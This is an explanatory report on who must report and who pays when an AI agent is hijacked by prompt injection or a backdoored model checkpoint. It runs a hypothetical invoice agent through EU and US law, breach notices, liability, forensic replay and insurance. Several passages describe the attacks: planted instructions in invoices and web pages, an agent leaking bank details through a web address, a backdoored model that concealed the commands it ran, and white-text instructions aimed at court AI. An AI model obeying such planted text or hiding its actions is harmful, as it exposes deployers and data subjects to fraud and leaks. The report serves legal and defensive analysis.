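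### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. This duty also covers products they sold before that date.

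Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends on how its maker supplies it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance places software that runs on the user's side in scope and excludes software that the user only reaches remotely. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* adds that the product must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, which can include supplying a free product that supports a paid service. The table applies these tests to agents, but its entries are inferences because the published tests do not mention agents.

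| Product | Covered by the reporting duty? |
|---|---|
| A commercial programming agent that customers install | Yes |
| An agent that customers use only in a browser | No |
| An installed agent whose model runs on its maker's servers | Yes, and probably including the model |
| A free, open-source harness that nobody monetises | No |
| The wholesaler's agent, built for its own use | No, because the company does not supply it to anyone |
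| A checkpoint published by itself | Unclear |

The third answer follows from a rule about remote processing. A manufacturer's server counts as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without that server. An installed agent could do very little without its model.

The last answer depends on whether a checkpoint counts as software. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. A checkpoint is mostly a file of numbers that does nothing until another program runs it, so the definition seems to exclude it. But the Act also covers components that a company sells separately, and the weights largely determine what an agent does. The question matters less if a manufacturer includes the weights in an agent, because the Act covers the whole agent. An uploader who earns nothing from a checkpoint would probably not have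 the duty either way.

A vulnerability becomes reportable only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains. A manufacturer would therefore not have to report a backdoor just because a scanner found it. Severe incidents include those that can introduce malicious code into a product, for example through the manufacturer's release process. The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 resembles that example, but it happened before the reporting duty began, and the duty would also depend on whether the package counts as commercially supplied.

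Manufacturers report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* sets out the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or one month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

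### US duties that do not depend on an AI law

In the United States, older laws cover many agents. The HIPAA Security Rule applies to health plans, most health-care providers and the contractors that handle electronic health information for them. They must analyse the risks to that information, control access to it and record activity in the systems that hold it. A hospital that lets an agent read patients' bills has these duties whether or not the agent uses a language model.

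A separate HIPAA rule requires notice to affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. It presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. A hospital without a record of what its agent sent would struggle to show that.

Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about serious cybersecurity incidents. Under rules adopted in 2023, a US company must file a disclosure within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. A leak of a few dozen employees' details would rarely be material to a large company, but the theft of its customer database might be.

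The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that unfair practices can include poor data security. A vendor that called its agent immune to prompt injection when its own tests showed otherwise could face a deception claim. Section 5 sets no general deadline for reporting a breach, but every US state has its own notification law.

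### What government guidance adds

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance, not law. Agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, co-wrote it. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026).

One of its scenarios closely resembles the invoice agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

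The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The invoice agent, which handles bank details and prepares payments, seems to exceed that limit. The guidance also recommends these controls:

- System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.
- Privileged actions should require credentials issued only when needed.
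- The agent should have no write access to its logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them.
- The organisation should be able to return the system to a known-good version.

The last recommendation is harder to follow with a backdoored model. If the checkpoint already contained the backdoor when the company downloaded it, every earlier version of the agent would contain the backdoor too. The guidance recommends obtaining components from trusted sources and testing agents, but it includes no procedure for certifying that a model has no backdoor.

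NIST's work on agents is also voluntary for most private companies. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, it asked the public for information on agent-specific threats, including prompt injection and poisoned models.

A regulator could still use such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have known when deciding whether security was appropriate under the GDPR or reasonable under US law. The wholesaler may depart from the guidance, but it should record why and what it did instead.

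### A leak to an unknown server

Suppose employees also send expense claims to the accounts inbox, and the invoice agent puts data from the claims into a web address and sends the request to a server that nobody at the company recognises.

| Time | What happens | Effect under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 December, 09:10 | The agent sends the data | A breach occurs, but nobody knows |
| Tuesday 8 December, 10:00 | A network monitor reports the unfamiliar server | The company must investigate promptly |
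| Tuesday 8 December, 16:00 | A developer decodes the address and finds the bank details of 40 employees and 12 sole traders | The company is aware, and the 72 hours begin |
| Friday 11 December, 16:00 | The 72 hours end | The data protection authority should have the notice |

The 72-hour period in Article 33 starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It allows the controller a short investigation to establish this. A regulator might still argue that the first alarm was clear enough, so the wholesaler would be safer counting from 10:00 on Tuesday. If a processor had discovered the leak, it would have had to tell the wholesaler without undue delay, and the wholesaler's 72 hours would normally have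 started when the processor told it.

The company need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, but stolen bank details could enable fraud. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell the affected people without undue delay. The GDPR does not give suppliers that are companies a right to such a notice, though their contracts may require one.

The GDPR's 72-hour limit for breach notices may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the AI Omnibus as part of a wider package that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notices only for high-risk breaches. A company that meets the current deadline would also meet the proposed one.

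The wholesaler does not have to report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it does not sell its agent. If it bought the harness from a commercial manufacturer and found evidence that the attack exploited a flaw in the harness, the manufacturer might have to report. The manufacturer's 24-hour reporting period would start once it was reasonably certain of the exploitation, which could be days after the wholesaler's own reporting period began.

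#### The logs the company needs

The notice to the data protection authority must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response. Where possible, it must give approximate numbers of people and records. The wholesaler needs four kinds of evidence to supply this and investigate the cause:

- the full tool call, including the complete web address, to show what the agent tried to send;
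- network records kept outside the agent's control, to show what left the company and when;
- the model's full context, to show what the agent had read and whether it contained planted instructions;
- the exact versions of the checkpoint and harness, with the permissions in force at the time.

If the log contains only the server's name, the company cannot tell which records leaked and may have to assume that the attacker received everything the agent could read. Asking the agent would not help, since the backdoored model that Haryati and Zychlinski built never disclosed the commands it had run.

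Detailed logs may contain the same bank details as the inbox, so the GDPR's limits on access and storage apply to them too. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' long, repetitive logs can make useful signals hard to find. The company should decide in advance how long to keep the logs and who can search them.

### When the flaw is in the weights

By Friday afternoon, the wholesaler may still not know whether a backdoor or a prompt injection caused the leak. The duty to notify does not depend on the cause, and Article 33 allows the wholesaler to send information in stages. The authority will still want to know what the wholesaler has done to prevent another leak, which is harder to answer if the fault is in the model.

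A backdoor may lack the location in the code, list of affected versions and corrected version that a conventional vulnerability usually has. If the company reproduces the leak in a sandbox, it can show that the model is unsafe, but it may not know what the trigger was or which other models derive from the same checkpoint. It may also be unable to tell deliberate poisoning from an accidental flaw.

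Prompt injection can also be hard to classify. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a successful injection might be evidence of an actively exploited vulnerability in a commercial agent. But all current models are open to prompt injection to some degree. If this weakness counts as a single vulnerability, the agent's manufacturer may never be able to fix it fully, but if each new wording counts separately, the manufacturer could owe a stream of reports. It would be more practical to focus on a specific failure, such as an unblocked route out of the system, because the manufacturer could fix that and test the repair.

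A developer also cannot fix weights with a small patch, the way one can replace a faulty line of code. The developer can retrain the model or replace it. Chen and colleagues found that retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. The wholesaler could not check whether the backdoor was gone without knowing the trigger.

This uncertainty affects when a manufacturer must file its final report under the Cyber Resilience Act, which is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. A complete correction for a backdoor may never become available. But blocking the route data leaves by, or withdrawing the checkpoint, would probably count as mitigation, so the manufacturer should not wait for proof that the backdoor is gone before filing.

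The wholesaler should be similarly careful about what it tells the data protection authority. It can verify that it disconnected the checkpoint, replaced the credentials the agent could reach, blocked the unknown server and checked the agent's stored memory. It should not claim to have removed the backdoor just because the retrained model passed its tests.

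## Who is liable when the agent causes a loss

The attacker should pay for a leak, but the wholesaler may know the attacker only by an account name on a public hub or an email address that no longer works. The loss then falls on someone else, and each of the remaining parties has reason to blame another.

| Party | In the wholesaler's case | What complicates a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whoever planted the backdoor or the instruction | Often anonymous, abroad or without money |
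| Original model developer | The company that did the pretraining | Others changed the model afterwards |
| Publisher of the fine-tuned checkpoint | The uploader | Unknown identity and no contract |
| Agent's vendor | None, because the wholesaler built the agent | A contract may cap what a vendor owes |
| Deployer | The wholesaler | It may have taken reasonable care |
| Injured person | An unpaid supplier, or an employee whose data leaked | Has little access to the evidence |

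The person who uploaded a backdoored model may be the attacker, or may have trained it in good faith on data that someone else had poisoned. The Indian Express, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reports that several defendants could face claims over one incident and then sue each other. A vendor might argue that the deployer gave the agent too many permissions, and the deployer might reply that the vendor's model followed a third party's instructions.

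### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, states that software is a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

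The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain its articles, list AI systems as software. They also include software that customers access only through the cloud.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
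- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Under the directive's recitals, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore covers neither a false supplier payment nor a leak of bank details, the losses an office agent seems most likely to cause.

Under these rules, someone whose commercial home assistant read a hostile web page and deleted their family photographs could claim the cost of recovering the files, unless they had a free backup. They could not claim if they also used the photographs for work.

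#### Proving the defect

The owner of the photographs must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

1. If the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results.
2. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the vendor complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

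The vendor may rebut these presumptions. According to the recitals, the owner can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements, and they presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage suffered. The Cyber Resilience Act will introduce many such requirements, but only from December 2027.

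It is unclear whether vulnerability to prompt injection makes an agent defective, since every current model is vulnerable to some degree. A vendor could argue that its model resists attacks as well as any other. The owner could answer that the harness should have asked before deleting thousands of files, a safeguard that does not depend on the model. A warning in the manual would not be enough to protect the vendor because, according to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

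Under Article 13, a manufacturer also remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, so the vendor cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The court may reduce the award if the owner was careless, for instance by not installing a security update.

#### A defect that nobody could have found

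Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence is unlikely to work for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly for years. It is more plausible for a backdoor. A vendor could point to the limits of current scanners and to the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that backdoors can be undetectable, although the strongest form of that proof does not cover large language models. But a vendor that never ran a scanner would struggle to argue that no scanner could have found the backdoor.

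#### Free checkpoints and home-made agents

The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. The same should apply to free model checkpoints, so a vendor that sells an agent built on someone else's checkpoint takes on the risk of a backdoor.

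The wholesaler could also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* adds that a company that trains an AI system on its own data could change the system enough to become liable as its manufacturer. If the invoice agent destroyed an employee's private files, the employee might therefore have a claim against the wholesaler under the directive.

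#### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and seven, including Ireland, that had taken first steps but published no draft. If Ireland misses the deadline, an injured person there could not normally enforce the directive directly against a private company.

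Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order third parties, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence. That could help someone who sues an agent's vendor but needs records from the company that supplied the model. However, the court will not presume a defect if a third party refuses.

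National laws will also differ in some details. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### Negligence and public warnings

The directive still allows claims for compensation on other grounds. A claimant suing in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

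The Indian Express expects AI companies to argue that they could not have foreseen what an agent did, and notes that this argument will become harder to make as incidents accumulate. It is already weak for prompt injection. In September 2025, SoylentNews (2025) reprinted a report on a new Claude feature whose documentation warned that hidden instructions in a file or website could make the model read sensitive data and send it out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its own warning about prompt injection in December 2025.

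These warnings affect deployers as well as vendors. Anthropic told users to monitor the feature closely, and an expert quoted in the report criticised this as unfairly passing the problem to them. If a company ignored that advice and lost data, Anthropic could argue that the company knew the risk, while the company could respond that Anthropic knew it first and released the feature anyway.

Foreseeing a danger is not enough to make a company negligent, because it may have done all that was reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost $B$ is less than the probability of the harm $P$ multiplied by its size $L$:

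$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose one in 500 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent, and the average loss is €9,000. The expected loss is €18 per request, while a phone call to the supplier costs perhaps €4 of the clerk's time. On these invented figures, the wholesaler should make the call. Nobody can do the same calculation for a backdoor scan, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many model checkpoints contain backdoors. A claimant could therefore prove more easily that the wholesaler was careless about payments than that it was careless in choosing its model.

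Courts may still reject a negligence claim against a distant developer. Courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses unless the two sides had a close relationship, such as adviser and client. The wholesaler has no such relationship with the company that pretrained the model.

### What *Moffatt* and California's AB 316 decide

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the reduced fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

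The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* makes it harder for a company to treat its software as a separate party, but it is a limited precedent for agents. It is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that nobody had attacked and that could only give information. The tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, so it asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. A company whose agent followed malicious instructions in an invoice could argue that it had taken such care.

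California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

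Under California's AB 316, the wholesaler could not defend a lawsuit simply by blaming its agent. It could probably still blame a fraudster who hid text or an uploader who planted a backdoor, because those defences blame a person, not the AI. The law does not say how a court should divide the loss between a deployer and an attacker nobody can find.

### Reported cases from 2026

There is no widely reported judgment or settlement on who pays for the loss when someone hijacks an agent through prompt injection or a backdoor. Confidential settlements and lower-court rulings may exist without press coverage.

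The reported rulings on prompt injection punished people who hid instructions in court filings. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* (2026) describes a Connecticut litigant who used tiny white text to tell any AI model to agree with him. The court does not use AI to review filings, but on 6 August the judge punished him for the attempt by requiring him to file on paper and in person. This appears to be the first US decision to sanction such an attack on a court, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). In Brazil, a labour court fined two lawyers about US$16,000 after its software detected a similar passage. Both courts knew who had filed the document, but a company that receives a fraudulent invoice usually does not know who sent it.

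Other disputes concern agents that intruded on someone else's systems. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a suit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents. According to The Indian Express, a US appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had broken a federal hacking law. Those agents were acting for their users, so the ruling does not settle how the law treats an agent that an outsider has redirected.

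US courts are also still deciding whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and the defendants called the chatbot a service. The court allowed the product-liability claim to proceed because it concerned alleged design defects, but did not decide whether the chatbot was defective (Moody's, *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*).

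### Contract caps and indemnities

Between two companies, the contract often matters more than any of these laws. It may cap the vendor's total liability, exclude certain losses, or include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses from specified events. Suppose a customer pays €24,000 a year for an agent, and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. If the vendor is at fault for a €150,000 loss, the customer can recover €24,000 and bears the other €126,000.

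Contractual caps on liability are not always enforceable. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that its own caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents. Companies must list their risks in such filings, so the warning does not mean Anthropic expects to lose. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what an injured person may claim.

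Customers should look for a contract clause that specifies who pays if instructions in a document hijack the agent, and that requires the vendor to preserve and share its logs. An indemnity limited to other risks, such as copyright claims, would not help after a false payment. The wholesaler has no such contract for its checkpoint. Free models usually come with a licence that disclaims all warranties, and the wholesaler would have to find the uploader before it could bring a claim.

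### Evidence that separates the causes

After a wrong payment, investigators can replay the agent's work in a sandbox, using the saved context and the same versions of the checkpoint and harness. They can then remove one piece of text at a time from the context, and repeat the test with another model. The table shows what the results would suggest, inferred from how the attacks work.

| Finding | Likely explanation |
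|---|---|
| The context tells the agent to pay the new account, and the payment stops without that sentence | Prompt injection, possibly helped by a backdoor |
| The payment stops without a harmless-looking string that other models ignore | Backdoor |
| The account number is nowhere in the context, but the model produces it every time | Backdoor, or tampering with the harness |
| The model misreads a figure, and the mistake varies between runs | Ordinary error |

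Each test needs many runs because models choose words partly at random. If none of 20 replays repeated the payment, the true rate of repeating it could still be about 14%.

A civil claimant usually has to show only that an explanation is more likely than not. Suppose the payment went to a stranger's working account, and the account number appeared nowhere in the agent's context. If the log is complete and the harness intact, the remaining explanations are an ordinary error or a backdoor. An error is unlikely to produce a working account number. International account numbers contain two check digits, which a random number would match only about one time in 97, and the account would also have to exist.

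Assume that a backdoor was initially 99 times less likely than an error. Assume too that a backdoor would produce such a number half the time and an error once in 10,000 times. The probability of a backdoor is then:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 98\%$$

These inputs are invented, but the example shows that strong evidence can make a rare cause the most probable one. The investigators would first have to check that the account did not belong to a past supplier, because the model could have memorised it from the company's invoices in its training data.

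Proof that the model has a backdoor does not show who planted it, because it could have come from the uploader or from a hostile invoice among the training examples. To help distinguish the two, the wholesaler should keep an untouched copy of the checkpoint it downloaded. If that copy also produces the false payment, suspicion falls on the uploader. If only the wholesaler's fine-tuned version does, the training invoices need checking, although fine-tuning might also have changed how an existing backdoor activates.

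### A false supplier payment

Suppose the invoice agent prepares a €9,000 payment to a fraudster and the clerk releases it in a batch. Paying the wrong person does not normally cancel a debt, so the wholesaler still owes the real supplier €9,000.

The wholesaler's bank will probably refuse a refund. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but the clerk authorised this one. A bank has also carried out an order correctly if it pays the account number it was given, even if that number belongs to someone else. It only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, so the wholesaler should call the bank immediately.

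Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a euro transfer, and warn the payer if it does not. Businesses can opt out of this check for batches of payments. If the wholesaler opted out to save time, it gave up a warning that might have stopped the fraud.

Liability is less certain if the agent releases payments itself. The bank could say that the company authorised them by giving the agent its login. Whether an agent's action can bind the organisation that deployed it is unsettled, according to Anthropic's filing. If a thief used stolen payment keys instead, as the LiteLLM malware could have allowed, the payment would look more clearly unauthorised. Even then, a business may have agreed to weaker protection than consumers get. In the United States, a bank can generally hold a business to a payment order if the bank followed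 a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on.

The cause affects whom the wholesaler can pursue:

| Cause | Possible source of compensation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The fraudster, or a vendor that promised protection | The wholesaler's own payment checks were weak |
| Backdoor | The uploader, or a vendor that sold the checkpoint | Finding the uploader and proving where the backdoor came from |
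| Ordinary error | The recipient, who normally has to return a mistaken payment | The recipient may have spent it |

The wholesaler, which built its own agent, may find it easiest to recover the money after an ordinary error, because an honest recipient has no reason to hide. If the cause was a backdoor or prompt injection, the wholesaler will probably bear the loss. A vendor or insurer would also ask why the payment tool accepted an account that did not match the supplier's record.

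### A leak of an employee's bank details

Suppose one of the 40 employees whose bank details leaked in December wants compensation. The employee can claim against the wholesaler, as controller, under Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-financial harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the leak.

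The employee does not have to prove whether a backdoor or an injection caused the leak. The wholesaler avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. In the 2023 case about the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller is not excused merely because outsiders obtained the data. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm.

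The wholesaler's best argument would be that it took appropriate precautions against a backdoor that nobody could reasonably have found. That would not explain why an agent for supplier invoices could read expense claims or contact an unknown server. The same questions would apply if an ordinary error had sent the data out, and the wholesaler would then have no attacker to blame.

If the wholesaler had used a vendor's hosted agent, the employee could also claim against the vendor if it had broken its own duties as a processor or acted outside the wholesaler's instructions. It is unclear whether a vendor meets either condition when its agent obeys a planted instruction. The logs could show whether the vendor's filter failed or the wholesaler had switched it off, which would affect how the two companies split the cost.

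Individual awards may be small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control over personal data alone. At that rate, the 40 employees and 12 sole traders would receive about €5,200 in total, though an Irish court could award a different amount. Anyone whose stolen details led to a theft could claim more.

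### What insurance may exclude

The cause of a loss can also determine whether insurance covers it. Crime policies often cover computer fraud but exclude, or cap at a lower amount, payments that a deceived employee made willingly. US federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether computer-fraud cover applies when a fraudster tricks a company into changing a supplier's bank details. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), the court held that it did not, because the fraudster's email was only incidental to the payments. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), another court held that it did. Employees made the payments in both cases, so neither ruling settles how such a policy applies to payments made by a deceived agent.

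Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions matter more for an agent that controls machinery than for one that pays invoices. For financial losses and leaks, a company would seek cover under its crime, cyber and professional liability policies, whose wording varies. Reed Smith advises companies to check their cover for exclusions before the new product liability rules apply. The wholesaler should ask its insurer in writing whether a payment the agent prepares after reading a hostile invoice counts as computer fraud, deception of an employee, or neither.
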